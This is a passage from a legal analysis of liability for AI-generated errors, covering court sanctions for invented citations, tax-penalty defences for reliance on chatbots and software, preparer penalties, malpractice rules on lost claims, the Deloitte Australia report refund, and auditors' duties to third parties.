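7. Repair the damage. That can mean telling the client, offering to pay for the opponent's wasted time and changing how the office works. The local lawyers in *Withers* reported themselves to the state bar, and Aycock counted this in their favour, though she fined them anyway.

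None of this guarantees leniency. It does avoid a second offence, and in *Lnu* the second offence cost far more than the first.

### England and other countries

English judges can also order lawyers to pay costs, but they leave more of the punishment to regulators. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a court led by Dame Victoria Sharp heard two cases together. In the first, a homelessness claim, a very junior barrister named Sarah Forey had cited five nonexistent cases. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that hired her to pay £2,000 each. In the second, an £89 million claim against a bank, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done using AI. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist.

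The court considered whether either lawyer was in contempt, for which a judge can send someone to prison. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false, or at least had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. The solicitor had believed his client's research, so the court ruled out contempt. Forey's case met the threshold for contempt proceedings because, in the court's view, she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it. The court did not start proceedings, partly because of her inexperience and unanswered questions about her training, and it warned others not to treat this as a precedent. It referred both lawyers to their regulators and said that a referral would usually be appropriate in such cases, since a public rebuke alone would rarely be enough.

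A regulator can impose penalties beyond a rebuke. California's State Bar Court fined a lawyer $1,000 over a single filing and suspended her for a year, of which she had to serve 30 days, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. The court counted her care for her sick father in her favour but found that she had caused significant harm because the judge had to spend time checking her citations.

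Charlotin's database records other approaches. In January 2026 an Israeli court in Nazareth denied the winning side its legal costs because its lawyer had cited an invented case, and a court in Tel Aviv dismissed a claim. A Chilean court fined a lawyer the same month. Withholding costs is a simple penalty in countries where the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs. American courts can seldom use it because each side usually pays its own legal fees.

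### Who gets caught

Charlotin's database listed 912 cases worldwide in late January 2026. Paykin cites a later count of over 1,394, apparently from the same database. Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, with a few exceptions that he calls judgment calls. He leaves out mere accusations and fake citations unrelated to AI, and the count can't include false citations that no one noticed. AI use is marked as implied in 44 of the newest 50 entries, so the total depends partly on inferences from the kind of error.

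People without lawyers accounted for 28 of those 50 entries, lawyers for 21 and a prosecutor for one. Two of the 50 were disputes with tax authorities, one British and one Australian, and the taxpayer had no lawyer in either case.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to study 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. She looked up each lawyer's firm and client's side. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Lawyers for plaintiffs were responsible in 56% of the cases and lawyers for defendants in 31%. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

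Small firms file a large share of all briefs, and Pfefferkorn did not have the number each kind of firm files, so these figures do not show that a brief from a small firm is more likely to contain an invented case. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, or settle a dispute about them before a judge writes an opinion. The study is better evidence about where help would do the most good, since a solo practitioner may have neither a second reader nor a full legal database.

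### Whether sanctions deter

Bush chose $15,000 partly because smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate", which he inferred from the continuing stream of cases. Pfefferkorn's 114 cases averaged about four a month. By 18 February 2026, according to Elrod, the database listed 239 cases involving American lawyers, an increase of roughly 29 a month since Pfefferkorn's count. The true acceleration is smaller, because the early average includes many quiet months and Charlotin adds older decisions as he finds them. But cases clearly rose while penalties got heavier.

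The rise in reported cases does not prove that sanctions fail. Suppose lawyers used AI in four times as many briefs and courts became twice as likely to notice a false citation. Reported cases would rise eightfold if lawyers were as careless as before. If cases rose only fivefold, lawyers would have become more careful, and sanctions might be one reason. Nobody has good figures for AI use or detection, so we cannot tell from the case counts whether lawyers have become more careful.

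Evidence about individual lawyers is more discouraging. Kathleen Wilson, who wrote the plaintiff's brief in *Withers*, apologised to Aycock at a hearing in January 2026. In March she filed two documents citing AI-invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Aycock had not yet fined her, but Wilson knew she had been caught. A judge had found Hersh reckless in a different case months before *Fletcher*. Five lawyers appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, one of them in four cases within 30 days. These repeat offenders show that getting caught does not stop every lawyer from doing it again, though a database of failures does not record the lawyers who reformed.

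The likelihood of punishment may deter lawyers more than its size, as criminologists have generally found for crime. Big fines are well publicized but unusual. Of the newest 50 entries in the January version of Charlotin's database, 20 ended with only a warning, and just five with a fine or an order to pay costs. Some of the rest were still pending. If a lawyer expects a 5% chance of a $2,500 fine, the expected cost is $125, which is less than many lawyers charge for half an hour. At $15,000 it is $750, which might pay for checking a short brief. Suspension and public embarrassment make the expected penalty much worse, but they only deter a lawyer who thinks about the risk. Wilson told Aycock that she had not known what a hallucinated case was. Aycock did not believe her, but a larger fine would do little to deter a lawyer who really did not know.

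Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers may not heed the warnings until every court makes them declare that they understand AI can make mistakes and every state bar requires training on it, though she expects some to sign the declaration and file invented cases anyway. A better test of deterrence would be to run citation-checking software on a random sample of briefs from before and after a ruling like *Whiting*, both in the Sixth Circuit and elsewhere. A court that ran the same software on every filing would also be far more likely to detect false citations, and might then be able to deter them with smaller fines.

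## Reliance as a defence to tax penalties

Tax penalties fall mainly on the client, unlike sanctions for false citations, which usually fall only on the lawyer. The client's best defence is often that a professional had approved the return.

### The penalty and the excuse

The IRS usually bases the 20% accuracy-related penalty on negligence or on a substantial understatement, which for an individual means more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. Negligence includes failing to check a deduction that would seem "too good to be true" to a prudent person, according to the regulations quoted in FBT Gibbons' *Avoiding IRS Accuracy Penalties for a Substantial Underpayment of Tax*.

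Section 6664(c) of the tax code removes the penalty from any part of the underpayment for which the taxpayer shows reasonable cause and good faith. The defence can therefore succeed for one deduction and fail for another in the same return. The Treasury regulation on this defence, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), gives examples of how much effort a taxpayer must make. In one, the defence fails for a man who dislikes doing his taxes, leaves them until 15 April and rushes through the return, making numerous errors, some of them to his own disadvantage. However, an isolated mistake in adding or copying a number is generally consistent with reasonable cause.

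Under the regulation, a company that relied on a wrong figure from its divisions, such as the cost of its inventory, also generally has reasonable cause if it had sensible internal controls designed to catch such errors. A company whose language model misread an invoice could make a similar argument if it routinely checked the model's work against the documents. But this part of the regulation concerns errors of fact, so it would not help a company that got a wrong answer about the law.

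### Relying on an adviser

*Neonatology* set three conditions for relying on an adviser: the adviser must be competent, the taxpayer must give the adviser full and accurate information, and the taxpayer must actually rely on the advice in good faith. The doctors in that case had relied on people who were selling them insurance, and they lost.

The Tax Adviser's *Avoiding an accuracy-related penalty through the reasonable-cause exception* (2018) collects cases on each condition. The adviser need not be a leading specialist. In *Grecian Magnesite Mining*, a Greek company had used a lawyer and accountant with 40 years' experience of tax returns, and the court rejected the IRS's argument that it should have hired an expert in international tax. The second condition often depends on paperwork. In *Smiling*, the taxpayers avoided the penalty on expenses for which they had given their accountant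 cancelled cheques, but not on an expense for which they could not show they had given him any records.

The third condition is the least predictable. In *Tucker*, a chief executive relied on one of the four biggest accounting firms, and the court excused him because it did not want to make taxpayers seek second opinions on complex law. In *Burke*, lawyers relabelled a businessman's investment in a scuba diving company as a loan after he had already paid the money. The court found that there were too many warning signs for a sophisticated businessman to have missed them.

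Taxpayers usually cannot reasonably rely on an adviser who promotes a tax scheme or profits from it, because the adviser has a conflict of interest. However, specialising in one kind of tax benefit does not by itself disqualify a firm. Federal Tax Procedure (2026) describes a decision in which the Tax Court excused from penalties the Georges, who had relied on alliantgroup, a major provider of advice on the research credit.

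For the machine-tool maker, the third condition depends on what its books showed. If the company paid $610,000, partly to settle the land dispute, the deduction matched its bank records and only a tax lawyer would have seen the mistake. If its books showed a payment of only $160,000, anyone in its finance department could have seen that the return was wrong.

Taxpayers still lose most of these cases. The Tax Adviser cites figures from the national taxpayer advocate showing that the IRS won roughly 80% of litigated accuracy-penalty cases in the most recent year covered. Taxpayers who claimed to have relied on a professional won over 30% of the time, perhaps partly because they had better records or better lawyers.

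### Blaming the software

Many Americans prepare their returns with programs such as TurboTax, which fill in the forms from the user's answers to questions. Taxpayers who blame the program for errors have mostly failed to avoid penalties. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court wrote that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it", and judges have repeated the line since.

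In *Lam* (2010), a TurboTax user had confused capital losses with ordinary ones on two years' returns. She compared herself to Timothy Geithner, then the Treasury Secretary, who had also made mistakes on his taxes with TurboTax. According to TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects "Geithner Defense"* (2010), the judge accepted that her errors were honest but upheld the penalty because she had consulted neither a professional nor the IRS website. In another case, Barry Bulakites, an insurance consultant, accused TurboTax of luring him into deductions. He lost them for two reasons that no software could have fixed. According to *Reliance on tax software does not let taxpayer off the hook* (Smalley, 2017), he had no paperwork for a $500,000 loan and had increased his alimony payments under an oral agreement that did not count.

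The Busches had a more sympathetic story in a case the Tax Court decided in 2022. They had paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest and typed in that amount. By their account, the program did not accept cents, so it dropped the decimal point and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125. The judge agreed that not every honest mistake deserves a penalty. But Procedurally Taxing, a blog on tax procedure, reports that he upheld this penalty because the couple had not reviewed the return. The deduction was two digits longer than the other figures on the page and stood out "like a sore thumb".

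In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), a U.S. Tax Court judge excused Kurt Olsen from the whole penalty for a mistake he made while entering data into tax software, though he still owed the tax. Olsen was a government patent attorney whose wife received interest from a trust set up by her mother's estate. The trust reported the interest on a Schedule K-1, a form the couple had never seen before, so Olsen bought a more sophisticated version of his tax software. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake copying the rest, and the interest did not appear on the return. The IRS determined that he had underpaid by $9,297 and added a 20% penalty of $1,859. It based the penalty only on the size of the understatement, which was well above the $5,000 threshold.

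Olsen and the Busches each made one data-entry error. The main difference is that Olsen reviewed his return and ran the program's checks before filing. His error was also harder to spot, since a missing amount is less noticeable than an extra two million dollars. The judge found him credible, noted that he had made no similar mistake elsewhere, and counted the upgrade as evidence of effort.

People called this the TurboTax defence, but the software had not caused the mistake. Wood (2011), in *No More Laughing At TurboTax Defense*, points out that Olsen's case would have been even stronger if he had entered everything correctly and the program had then gone wrong. Marr, in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, argues that the court should not have excused him. Other taxpayers cannot rely on the decision as precedent because Olsen used the Tax Court's simplified procedure for small cases,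 which also prevents either side from appealing. *Busch* was decided under the same procedure.

Two more detailed decisions concern mistakes of law. In *Simonsen* (2018), a lawyer who was not a tax specialist sold her home for less than the mortgage and used TurboTax to report the sale. She wrongly treated the sale and the bank's forgiveness of the remaining debt as separate transactions, but the law was unclear and her approach was consistent with the IRS's instructions, so the court excused her and her husband from the penalty. In *Galloway*, the taxpayers claimed a fifth year of an education credit that the statute clearly limits to four. They said they were trying to follow a program's instructions, but the court held that nobody can reasonably misunderstand a settled, unambiguous rule.

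### Whether a chatbot's answer is "advice"

The line from *Bunney* does not settle the question for chatbots, because a user can enter every fact correctly and still get a wrong answer about the law. Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* describes a chatbot telling a taxpayer that cryptocurrency income under $3,000 need not be reported. Under *Galloway*, the taxpayer's own misunderstanding of a clear rule is no excuse. But if an accountant had given the same wrong answer, the taxpayer might well have escaped the penalty. A lot therefore depends on whether the chatbot's answer counts as advice.

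Treasury Regulation 1.6664-4(c) defines advice as any communication setting out "the analysis or conclusion of a person, other than the taxpayer". *Framework for the Reasonable Cause and Good Faith Defense* (2026) still quotes that definition. The advice can take any form, and the taxpayer may rely on it directly or indirectly.

As with "another person" in Circular 230, the best argument for including AI is that the person is the company behind it. Ordinary tax software treats an expense as deductible because somebody at the company decided that it should, so the result is arguably the company's conclusion. The same may be true of some tax chatbots. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024), tax preparation companies generally have accountants and tax law experts review the material their assistants draw on. The reasoning in *Boyle*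 also supports including AI, because taxpayers who cannot spot an adviser's legal error cannot spot a chatbot's either. Many of them use a chatbot because they cannot afford an accountant.

The wording is harder to satisfy with a general chatbot, because nobody at the company has reached any conclusion about the taxpayer. A chatbot may pass on a real person's analysis, for instance by summarising an accountant's article, and the word "indirectly" leaves some room for this. But the regulation also requires advice to take all pertinent facts into account, and the accountant knew nothing about the taxpayer.

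Even if a chatbot counted as a person, a taxpayer who relied on one would have trouble satisfying *Neonatology*. An accountant knows which facts matter and asks for them, whereas a chatbot may answer the question as typed without asking for missing facts. The taxpayer would also have to show that the tool was competent, even though many such products carry notices that users should verify the answers. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, tells taxpayers not to rely solely on AI for tax advice, although its page does not mention penalties. It cites a *Washington Post* test in which two tax companies' chatbots gave wrong or irrelevant first answers to up to half of 16 complex questions. That test dates from 2024 and probably understates current products' abilities, so a taxpayer might now have better evidence of competence.

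The strongest objection to letting a general chatbot's answer excuse a taxpayer may be that the IRS would usually have no one left to penalise, whereas an accountant who causes a client to underpay can also face a penalty and can lose a licence. People could also shop for a favourable answer at almost no cost.

Siva makes a different argument in Bloomberg Government, based on *Boyle*'s distinction between legal advice and routine tasks such as filing on time. Siva argues that checking that a citation exists is a routine task, and that delegating it to AI therefore does not excuse a failure to do it. This is convincing for someone writing a brief, but less so for a taxpayer who asks whether a payment is deductible, because that is a question of law of the kind people pay advisers to answer.

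On the present wording, a general chatbot's answer is probably not advice, while a tax company's own assistant is a closer case. But a taxpayer can have reasonable cause without advice. In *Janangelo*, which Freeman Law summarises, a wife escaped the penalty because she had reasonably relied on her husband to prepare their joint returns, although he was liable for fraud. A taxpayer who uses a chatbot to find the relevant IRS publication, then reads and follows it, has made a real effort to get the tax right, much as Olsen did by buying better software, whereas someone who copies the chatbot's answer onto the return has made hardly any effort.

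A saved chatbot conversation could be important evidence of a taxpayer's effort to report the correct tax. In *Morales* (2012), two taxpayers blamed TurboTax for an $8,000 first-time homebuyer credit that each had wrongly claimed. The U.S. Tax Court noted that they had produced neither the program's instructions nor the information they had entered, and each had to pay a $1,600 penalty. A chatbot user can easily keep both. But a log showing that the user rephrased the question until the chatbot agreed would help the IRS more than the taxpayer.

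Treasury could settle much of this by regulation. *The TurboTax Defense*, by Mock and Shurtz, calls for detailed rules on when reliance on software is an excuse. *Tax Advice and AI*, by Soled and Galler, considers how Congress, Treasury, the IRS and the courts should respond to taxpayers who rely on generative AI.

### When the adviser used AI

A client whose accountant used a language model is in a much better position than a taxpayer who relied on one directly, because the accountant is a person and adopts the model's conclusion by sending it to the client. According to The Tax Adviser, courts look at what the taxpayer knew, not what the adviser knew, and do not expect taxpayers to monitor their advisers' research.

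The IRS would still have an argument if the advice rested on an invented case. The regulation requires advice to be based on the law as it relates to the facts and not on unreasonable legal assumptions, even if the client could not have known that the adviser had broken these requirements. A strict reading could deprive the machine-tool maker of its defence because its tax partner never looked up a citation. That would defeat the purpose of *Boyle*, since the company hired the partner because it could not judge the law itself. A court would probably excuse the company, but Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) treats reliance on an accountant who uses AI as an open question.

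No American court appears to have ruled on whether reliance on AI is a defence to the accuracy-related penalty. In *Clinco* (2026), the Tax Court dealt with invented authorities used to argue a case rather than to prepare a return. Judge Mark Holmes warned that such authorities can make a case collapse, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions*.

The most useful recent decision is about ordinary software and a different penalty. Dealers Auto Auction, an Arizona company, had to report every cash receipt above $10,000. After an earlier lapse it bought a program to do this, but still failed to file many reports, and the IRS penalized it $118,140. The IRS argued that relying on software can never be reasonable cause. In 2025 the Tax Court rejected that "blanket assertion" but upheld the penalty, because the company had not shown that the software was at fault. It had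 no evidence of how it had installed the program or trained its staff. Its reports had fallen from 212 in 2014 to 116 in 2016, and it could not explain why that drop had seemed reasonable. A company that blames an AI tool will probably need the same kinds of evidence.

### British penalties

The question of what counts as a person doesn't arise in British law, because the penalty for an inaccurate return depends on the taxpayer's behaviour. De Freitas, Randall and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence in tax* that a taxpayer who took reasonable care normally pays no penalty. A careless one pays up to 30% of the tax at stake, and one who deliberately files a wrong return and conceals it can pay up to 100%. They expect HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) to treat relying on unchecked AI output as careless. In their example, a taxpayer asks an AI tool whether a relief applies, then checks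 HMRC's guidance and writes down why the conditions seem to be met. Those notes are good evidence of care even if the answer is wrong.

Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on AI Use in Tax Software* (2026) reports that, under HMRC's January 2026 guidance for software developers, AI products should flag complex rules and, where needed, prompt users to check the results. This may indirectly affect penalty cases, because a taxpayer who clicked past such a prompt will look more careless than one who never saw one.

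British tribunals do not seem to have decided whether relying on AI can excuse a penalty either. In *Harber* (2023), a taxpayer argued that she had a reasonable excuse for not reporting a capital gain, but AI was involved only in the nine invented decisions she cited in support, according to Cattell's *AI at the tax tribunal*. In *Gunnarsson* (2025), a man who represented himself cited three decisions that did not exist. According to ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI*, one of them supposedly found that a taxpayer had reasonably relied on an accountant.

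Decisions about human advice suggest that a tribunal would look closely at the circumstances. Tax Journal's *Krason careless conduct* reports that HMRC called the taxpayer in *Krason* (2026) careless, partly because he had not obtained written advice, and that the tribunal disagreed. Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC* reports that two pension scheme administrators in *Hill* (2026) had no reasonable excuse for ignoring HMRC's notices, even though their adviser had consistently told them that no response was necessary. It adds that the Upper Tribunal set aside the approach to the size of their penalties. If consistent advice from a human specialist can fail to provide a reasonable excuse, a chatbot's assurance that a taxpayer may ignore a notice is unlikely to provide one.

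### The preparer's own penalty

American preparers face a separate penalty under Section 6694 of the Internal Revenue Code. If a return understates the tax because of an undisclosed position without substantial authority, the preparer owes the greater of $1,000 or half of what it earned from the return. The penalty applies if the preparer knew or had reason to know of the position, even without realising that it was unsound. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of those earnings. A preparer paid $600 for a return would therefore owe $1,000, or $5,000 for wilful or reckless conduct. If the fee were $40,000, the penalties would be $20,000 and $30,000.

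Someone who never signs the return can also be a preparer if their advice determines a substantial part of it. Within a firm, the IRS generally penalises the individual primarily responsible for the position, often the supervisor, so the machine-tool maker's tax partner is more likely to be penalised than the associate. The firm may also owe a penalty if it had no reasonable procedure for reviewing the position or recklessly ignored the one it had. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a firm that earned $50,000 faces a penalty of $25,000, less the $1,875 that the IRS has already charged an individual preparer.

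Preparers have their own reasonable cause defence to the smaller penalty. As under Circular 230, they may generally rely on a client's information without verifying it. They may also rely on advice from another adviser, another preparer or an "other party" they had reason to think was competent. Even if an AI company counts as such a party, the defence would rarely help, because the preparer loses it if the advice was unreasonable on its face, if its source did not have all the relevant facts, or if the law had changed since the advice was given. A model's draft can easily be based on incomplete facts or outdated law, and a preparer who has checked for all three problems has already done much of the work of verifying the draft.

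The regulations treat an isolated error, such as a slip in arithmetic, more leniently unless it was so obvious or large that a review should have caught it. A firm's normal office practice also counts in the preparer's favour if it is a system for promoting accuracy, with checklists and review procedures, under which such an error would be rare. The preparer must have followed that practice on the return in question. Tested software can be part of the system, but a preparer who skipped the review cannot rely on the software alone.

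A preparer loses this defence if the same or a similar error appears on numerous returns, however good the office practice, according to the guide *Avoiding Tax Return Preparer Penalties*. AI makes this limit more important because a tool that misapplies a rule can repeat the error on every return to which the rule applies, and the firm could owe at least $1,000 on each.

The client and the adviser can therefore get opposite results from the same mistake. Suppose the machine-tool maker paid its law firm $12,000 for the memo. The company can probably avoid its $18,900 penalty because it relied on the tax partner. The partner relied on a language model's draft and has no comparable excuse, since anyone who looked up the Tax Court decision would have found that it did not exist. The preparer penalty would be $6,000, or $9,000 if the IRS proved recklessness. Either amount is less than half the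 company's penalty, so the IRS collects less than if the company had carelessly prepared the return itself.

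## Negligence claims by clients and investors

The machine-tool maker can probably avoid its tax penalty, but it still has to pay someone to correct the return and deal with the IRS. To recover that cost, it must sue the law firm for malpractice, which usually means negligence by a professional. The company has to prove that the firm owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused a loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

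A firm nearly always owes its own client a duty of care, and a partner who never looked up a cited case will have trouble denying a breach. Claims over AI errors are more likely to fail on causation or loss.

### How a client proves carelessness

Long before language models existed, courts had worked out how much legal research a client can expect from a lawyer. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the California Supreme Court voted 5–2, in an opinion by Justice Mosk, to uphold a $100,000 jury award against a divorce lawyer, Jerome Lewis. Lewis had told Rosemary Smith that she had no share in her husband's National Guard pensions, the couple's only significant asset. The standard reference works of the time generally treated such pensions as shared property, and Lewis had made the same claim for earlier clients.

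Under Mosk's rule, lawyers do not guarantee that their opinions are right, and they are not liable for failing to predict how a court will settle a debatable point. But they must know the basic principles that well-informed lawyers know, and must find the further rules that standard research would readily reveal. Even if the law is unsettled, they must do enough research to make an informed judgment. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether Smith had a share in the federal pension, one of the two at issue. Lewis could still be negligent about that pension, because he had not done any reasonable research on it.

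A lawyer who copies a model's answer to a debatable question without reading any authorities is in much the same position as Lewis, because the lawyer has not made an informed judgment, even if the answer is defensible. But a lawyer who reads the authorities and then takes what proves to be the losing side of an open question has met the standard, even if a chatbot first suggested the argument.

Jurors seldom know what a competent lawyer would have done, so the client usually calls another lawyer as an expert witness. *Aloy v. Mash* (1985) also concerned a divorce lawyer who had not claimed a share of a military pension. The client's expert stated that he would have told her she had some interest in the pension, and that the only issue was whether federal law overrode the state's rule. The California Supreme Court allowed her claim to go to trial. Many courts let jurors judge an obvious blunder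 without an expert, and citing a nonexistent case may well be one.

Expert witnesses will find it harder to describe the careful use of AI than its misuse. In New England Biz Law Update's *Experts foresee possible legal malpractice risk for those who eschew AI* (2026), the Boston lawyer Christopher Hart sees clear limits on misuse but no standard yet for how a reasonable lawyer should use AI to help clients. An expert can fill part of that gap with professional rules and scholarship. Conley (2025), a law professor at the University of Montana, argues that a lawyer's informed decision-making includes verifying a tool's output. *The Dual Edge*, published by the American Intellectual Property Law Association, goes further and treats any failure to cross-check AI-generated legal or technical information as a breach. That standard is right for a court brief but too broad for other work, since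 the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 lets lawyers rely on tested samples for some tasks.

Breaking an ethics rule does not usually give the client a claim. The American Bar Association's model rules state that a violation should not by itself create a right to sue or a presumption that the lawyer breached a duty to the client, though it may be evidence of a breach. The rules exist to guide and discipline lawyers, and a regulator can act on a violation that harmed nobody. According to the National Law Review's *New ABA Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, a court may also allow a lawyer's failure to follow Opinion 512 as evidence, but the opinion does not decide the case. In a claim against an accountant, failure to follow the AICPA's section 1.4, an auditing standard or the firm's own AI policy could also be used as evidence.

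### When a false citation costs the client nothing

A client must show that the error left them worse off, and often it did not. If a brief cites an invented case for a hopeless argument, the client would have lost anyway. If real authority supports the argument, the client may win despite the citation, as the clients in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* did. The lawyers in those cases paid fines, but their clients had little to sue for, except perhaps the fee for a defective brief.

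Fortune (2026) reported that an Alabama family lost a trust dispute in April 2026 when the state's supreme court dismissed their appeal because their lawyer had cited nonexistent cases. The family could easily show that the citations caused the dismissal, but to recover the value of the trust claim, they would also have to show that the appeal should have succeeded.

The most expensive AI errors may be in work that never goes before a court. EPIC, an insurance broker, surveys 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of the 200 largest American law firms. In its 2026 survey, business deals, securities work, and trusts and estates accounted for most malpractice claims and the largest losses. If a model drops a price adjustment from a contract to sell a company, the seller could lose millions. A buyer who benefits from the omission has less reason to mention it than a litigant has to expose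 an invented case in an opponent's brief.

### A lost claim with a 30% chance

Suppose a lawyer relies, without checking, on a language model's answer that a client has four years to sue a supplier, when the law allows two. The lawyer files in the third year, and the court dismisses the claim as too late. The claim was for $200,000 and had a 30% chance of success.

In most US states, a client who sues a lawyer over a lost claim must prove that the claim had a more than 50% chance of winning. The malpractice court decides the lost claim as the first court should have, in what lawyers call a trial within a trial. A client whose claim had a 30% chance gets nothing, even though the original defendant might have paid something to settle.

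If a client lost a 30% chance of recovering $200,000, an English court can value that chance at $60,000. The client must first prove that they would probably have brought the claim, and the chance must be real, not negligible. In *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019), a former miner lost because he could not prove that he would have made an honest claim for the benefit his solicitors had overlooked.

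| Chance that the lost claim would have won | Damages in most US states | Damages in England |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0 | $60,000 |
| 60% | $200,000 | $120,000 |

The American rule sometimes favours the client. If lawyers ruin 100 claims like that in the second row, the clients lose chances worth $12 million in total and can recover $20 million. But if lawyers ruin 100 claims like that in the first row, the clients lose chances worth $6 million and recover nothing. A tool that gave many lawyers the same wrong deadline could destroy hundreds of weak claims, and none of the lawyers would have to pay damages.

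The English rule seems fairer to the client, because an ordinary plaintiff at least gets a trial and can use the prospect of it to negotiate a settlement. The best defence of the American rule is that a plaintiff with a 30% case usually gets nothing after an ordinary trial either, and that any percentage the court assigns is largely guesswork.

In *Smith v. Lewis* damages were simpler to calculate, because Smith's right to share the larger pension was clear. Mosk measured them as the value of the claim she had lost. An economist valued the two pensions at $322,032, half of which is $161,016, so the evidence easily supported the jury's award of $100,000.

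### Claims that clients have made so far

Seven of the 13 insurers that EPIC surveyed had seen an increase in AI-related claims over the past year, whereas insurers in earlier surveys had worried about AI but seen no claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). This is good evidence that clients have begun to complain, but weaker evidence about lawsuits, because the figure counts insurers rather than claims, and an insurance claim can begin with a client's letter and end in a private settlement.

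Named lawsuits are hard to find. No well-known judgment has awarded a client damages against a lawyer or an accountant over an AI error, so nobody can yet say how such cases usually end. This could be because clients don't know that a model caused the mistake, losses take years to appear, and many losses are too small to justify the cost of suing. Insurers also have good reason to settle embarrassing cases early. The best-documented dispute between a professional firm and its client over AI errors arose in Australia and ended without a lawsuit.

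### Deloitte Australia

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte did this work as a consultant and not as an auditor of accounts. Its final report, dated 4 July 2025, contained errors that a journalist from the Australian Financial Review put to the department in August. Correspondence that DEWR (2025) later released describes the first group:

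- The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book existed.
- It cited an article by Carolyn Adams that also seems not to exist.
- It gave a false title to a real article by Terry Carney and cited it in support of principles for designing the system. According to the journalist's enquiry, Carney actually argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

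A second set of documents from DEWR (2025) covers the errors about *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case on welfare debts. Deloitte's report attributed two sentences to "Justice Davis", citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order. The judge's name was Davies, and the order contained neither those paragraphs nor the quoted words. In three places the report gave *Amato* the citation of an unrelated migration case.

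The department had looked at the footnotes before it accepted the report. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links and missing page numbers, but treated them as formatting problems. The false references were discovered because an academic who knew the field read them. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) names the academic as Christopher Rudge. After the journalist asked questions, someone went through the references one at a time and marked each as accurate or in need of review, with several notes reading "Unable to find".

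On 2 September Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. A model completing a citation may have to guess a missing year, title or page. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references without telling DEWR that AI was the cause. Deloitte had also broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

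Rishniw demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, because that payment depended on the report meeting professional quality standards. Deloitte issued a corrected version on 26 September and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. In a letter of apology in October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had paid the refund, which was about 22% of the price. The Australian Greens demanded a full refund in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

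The department did not have to prove negligence to get this money. It argued that it had paid for work of a certain quality and had not received it. It would have struggled to recover more in a negligence suit, because it still stood by the report's findings and could hardly show that the false references had led it into a costly decision. For a client in that position, a contract that ties the last payment to the quality of the work may be worth more than the right to sue for negligence.

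### Who else can sue an accountant

An auditor's mistake often hurts people who never hired the auditor. If a company collapses after a bad audit, its liquidator can sue in the company's name because the company was the auditor's client. Lenders and investors first have to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care.

The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet, which showed a net worth of about $1 million although the company was insolvent. The accountants supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but without knowing which ones. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on a copy, lent money and lost it. New York's highest court rejected its negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that allowing such claims could expose accountants, for one careless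 slip, to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a new trial on fraud, because gross negligence can be evidence that accountants did not believe their own certificate.

Many states now follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law. Under it, an accountant can owe a duty to a limited group of people without knowing their names. The accountant must intend to guide that group, or know that the client will pass the information to it. The loss must also come from the transaction the accountant had in mind or a substantially similar one.

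California adopted a version of this rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Investors had bought into Osborne Computer shortly before it failed, after Arthur Young approved accounts that showed a small profit when the company had actually made a loss. A jury awarded them about $4.3 million for negligence, but the state's supreme court overturned the award. It held that only the client can sue for negligence in the audit itself. People within the section 552 group can sue over a negligent misstatement in the audit report, and anyone who relied on the report can sue for fraud if the auditor should have foreseen that reliance.

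In the English case *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics business, and then took it over. Caparo alleged that Fidelity's audited profit of £1.3 million should have been a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, either as an outside investor or as an existing shareholder buying more shares. The law requires audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise the directors, not so that individuals can decide what to buy.

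The table applies the four rules to people who might rely on a negligent audit.

| Who relied on the audit | *Ultramares* | Section 552 | *Bily* | *Caparo* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
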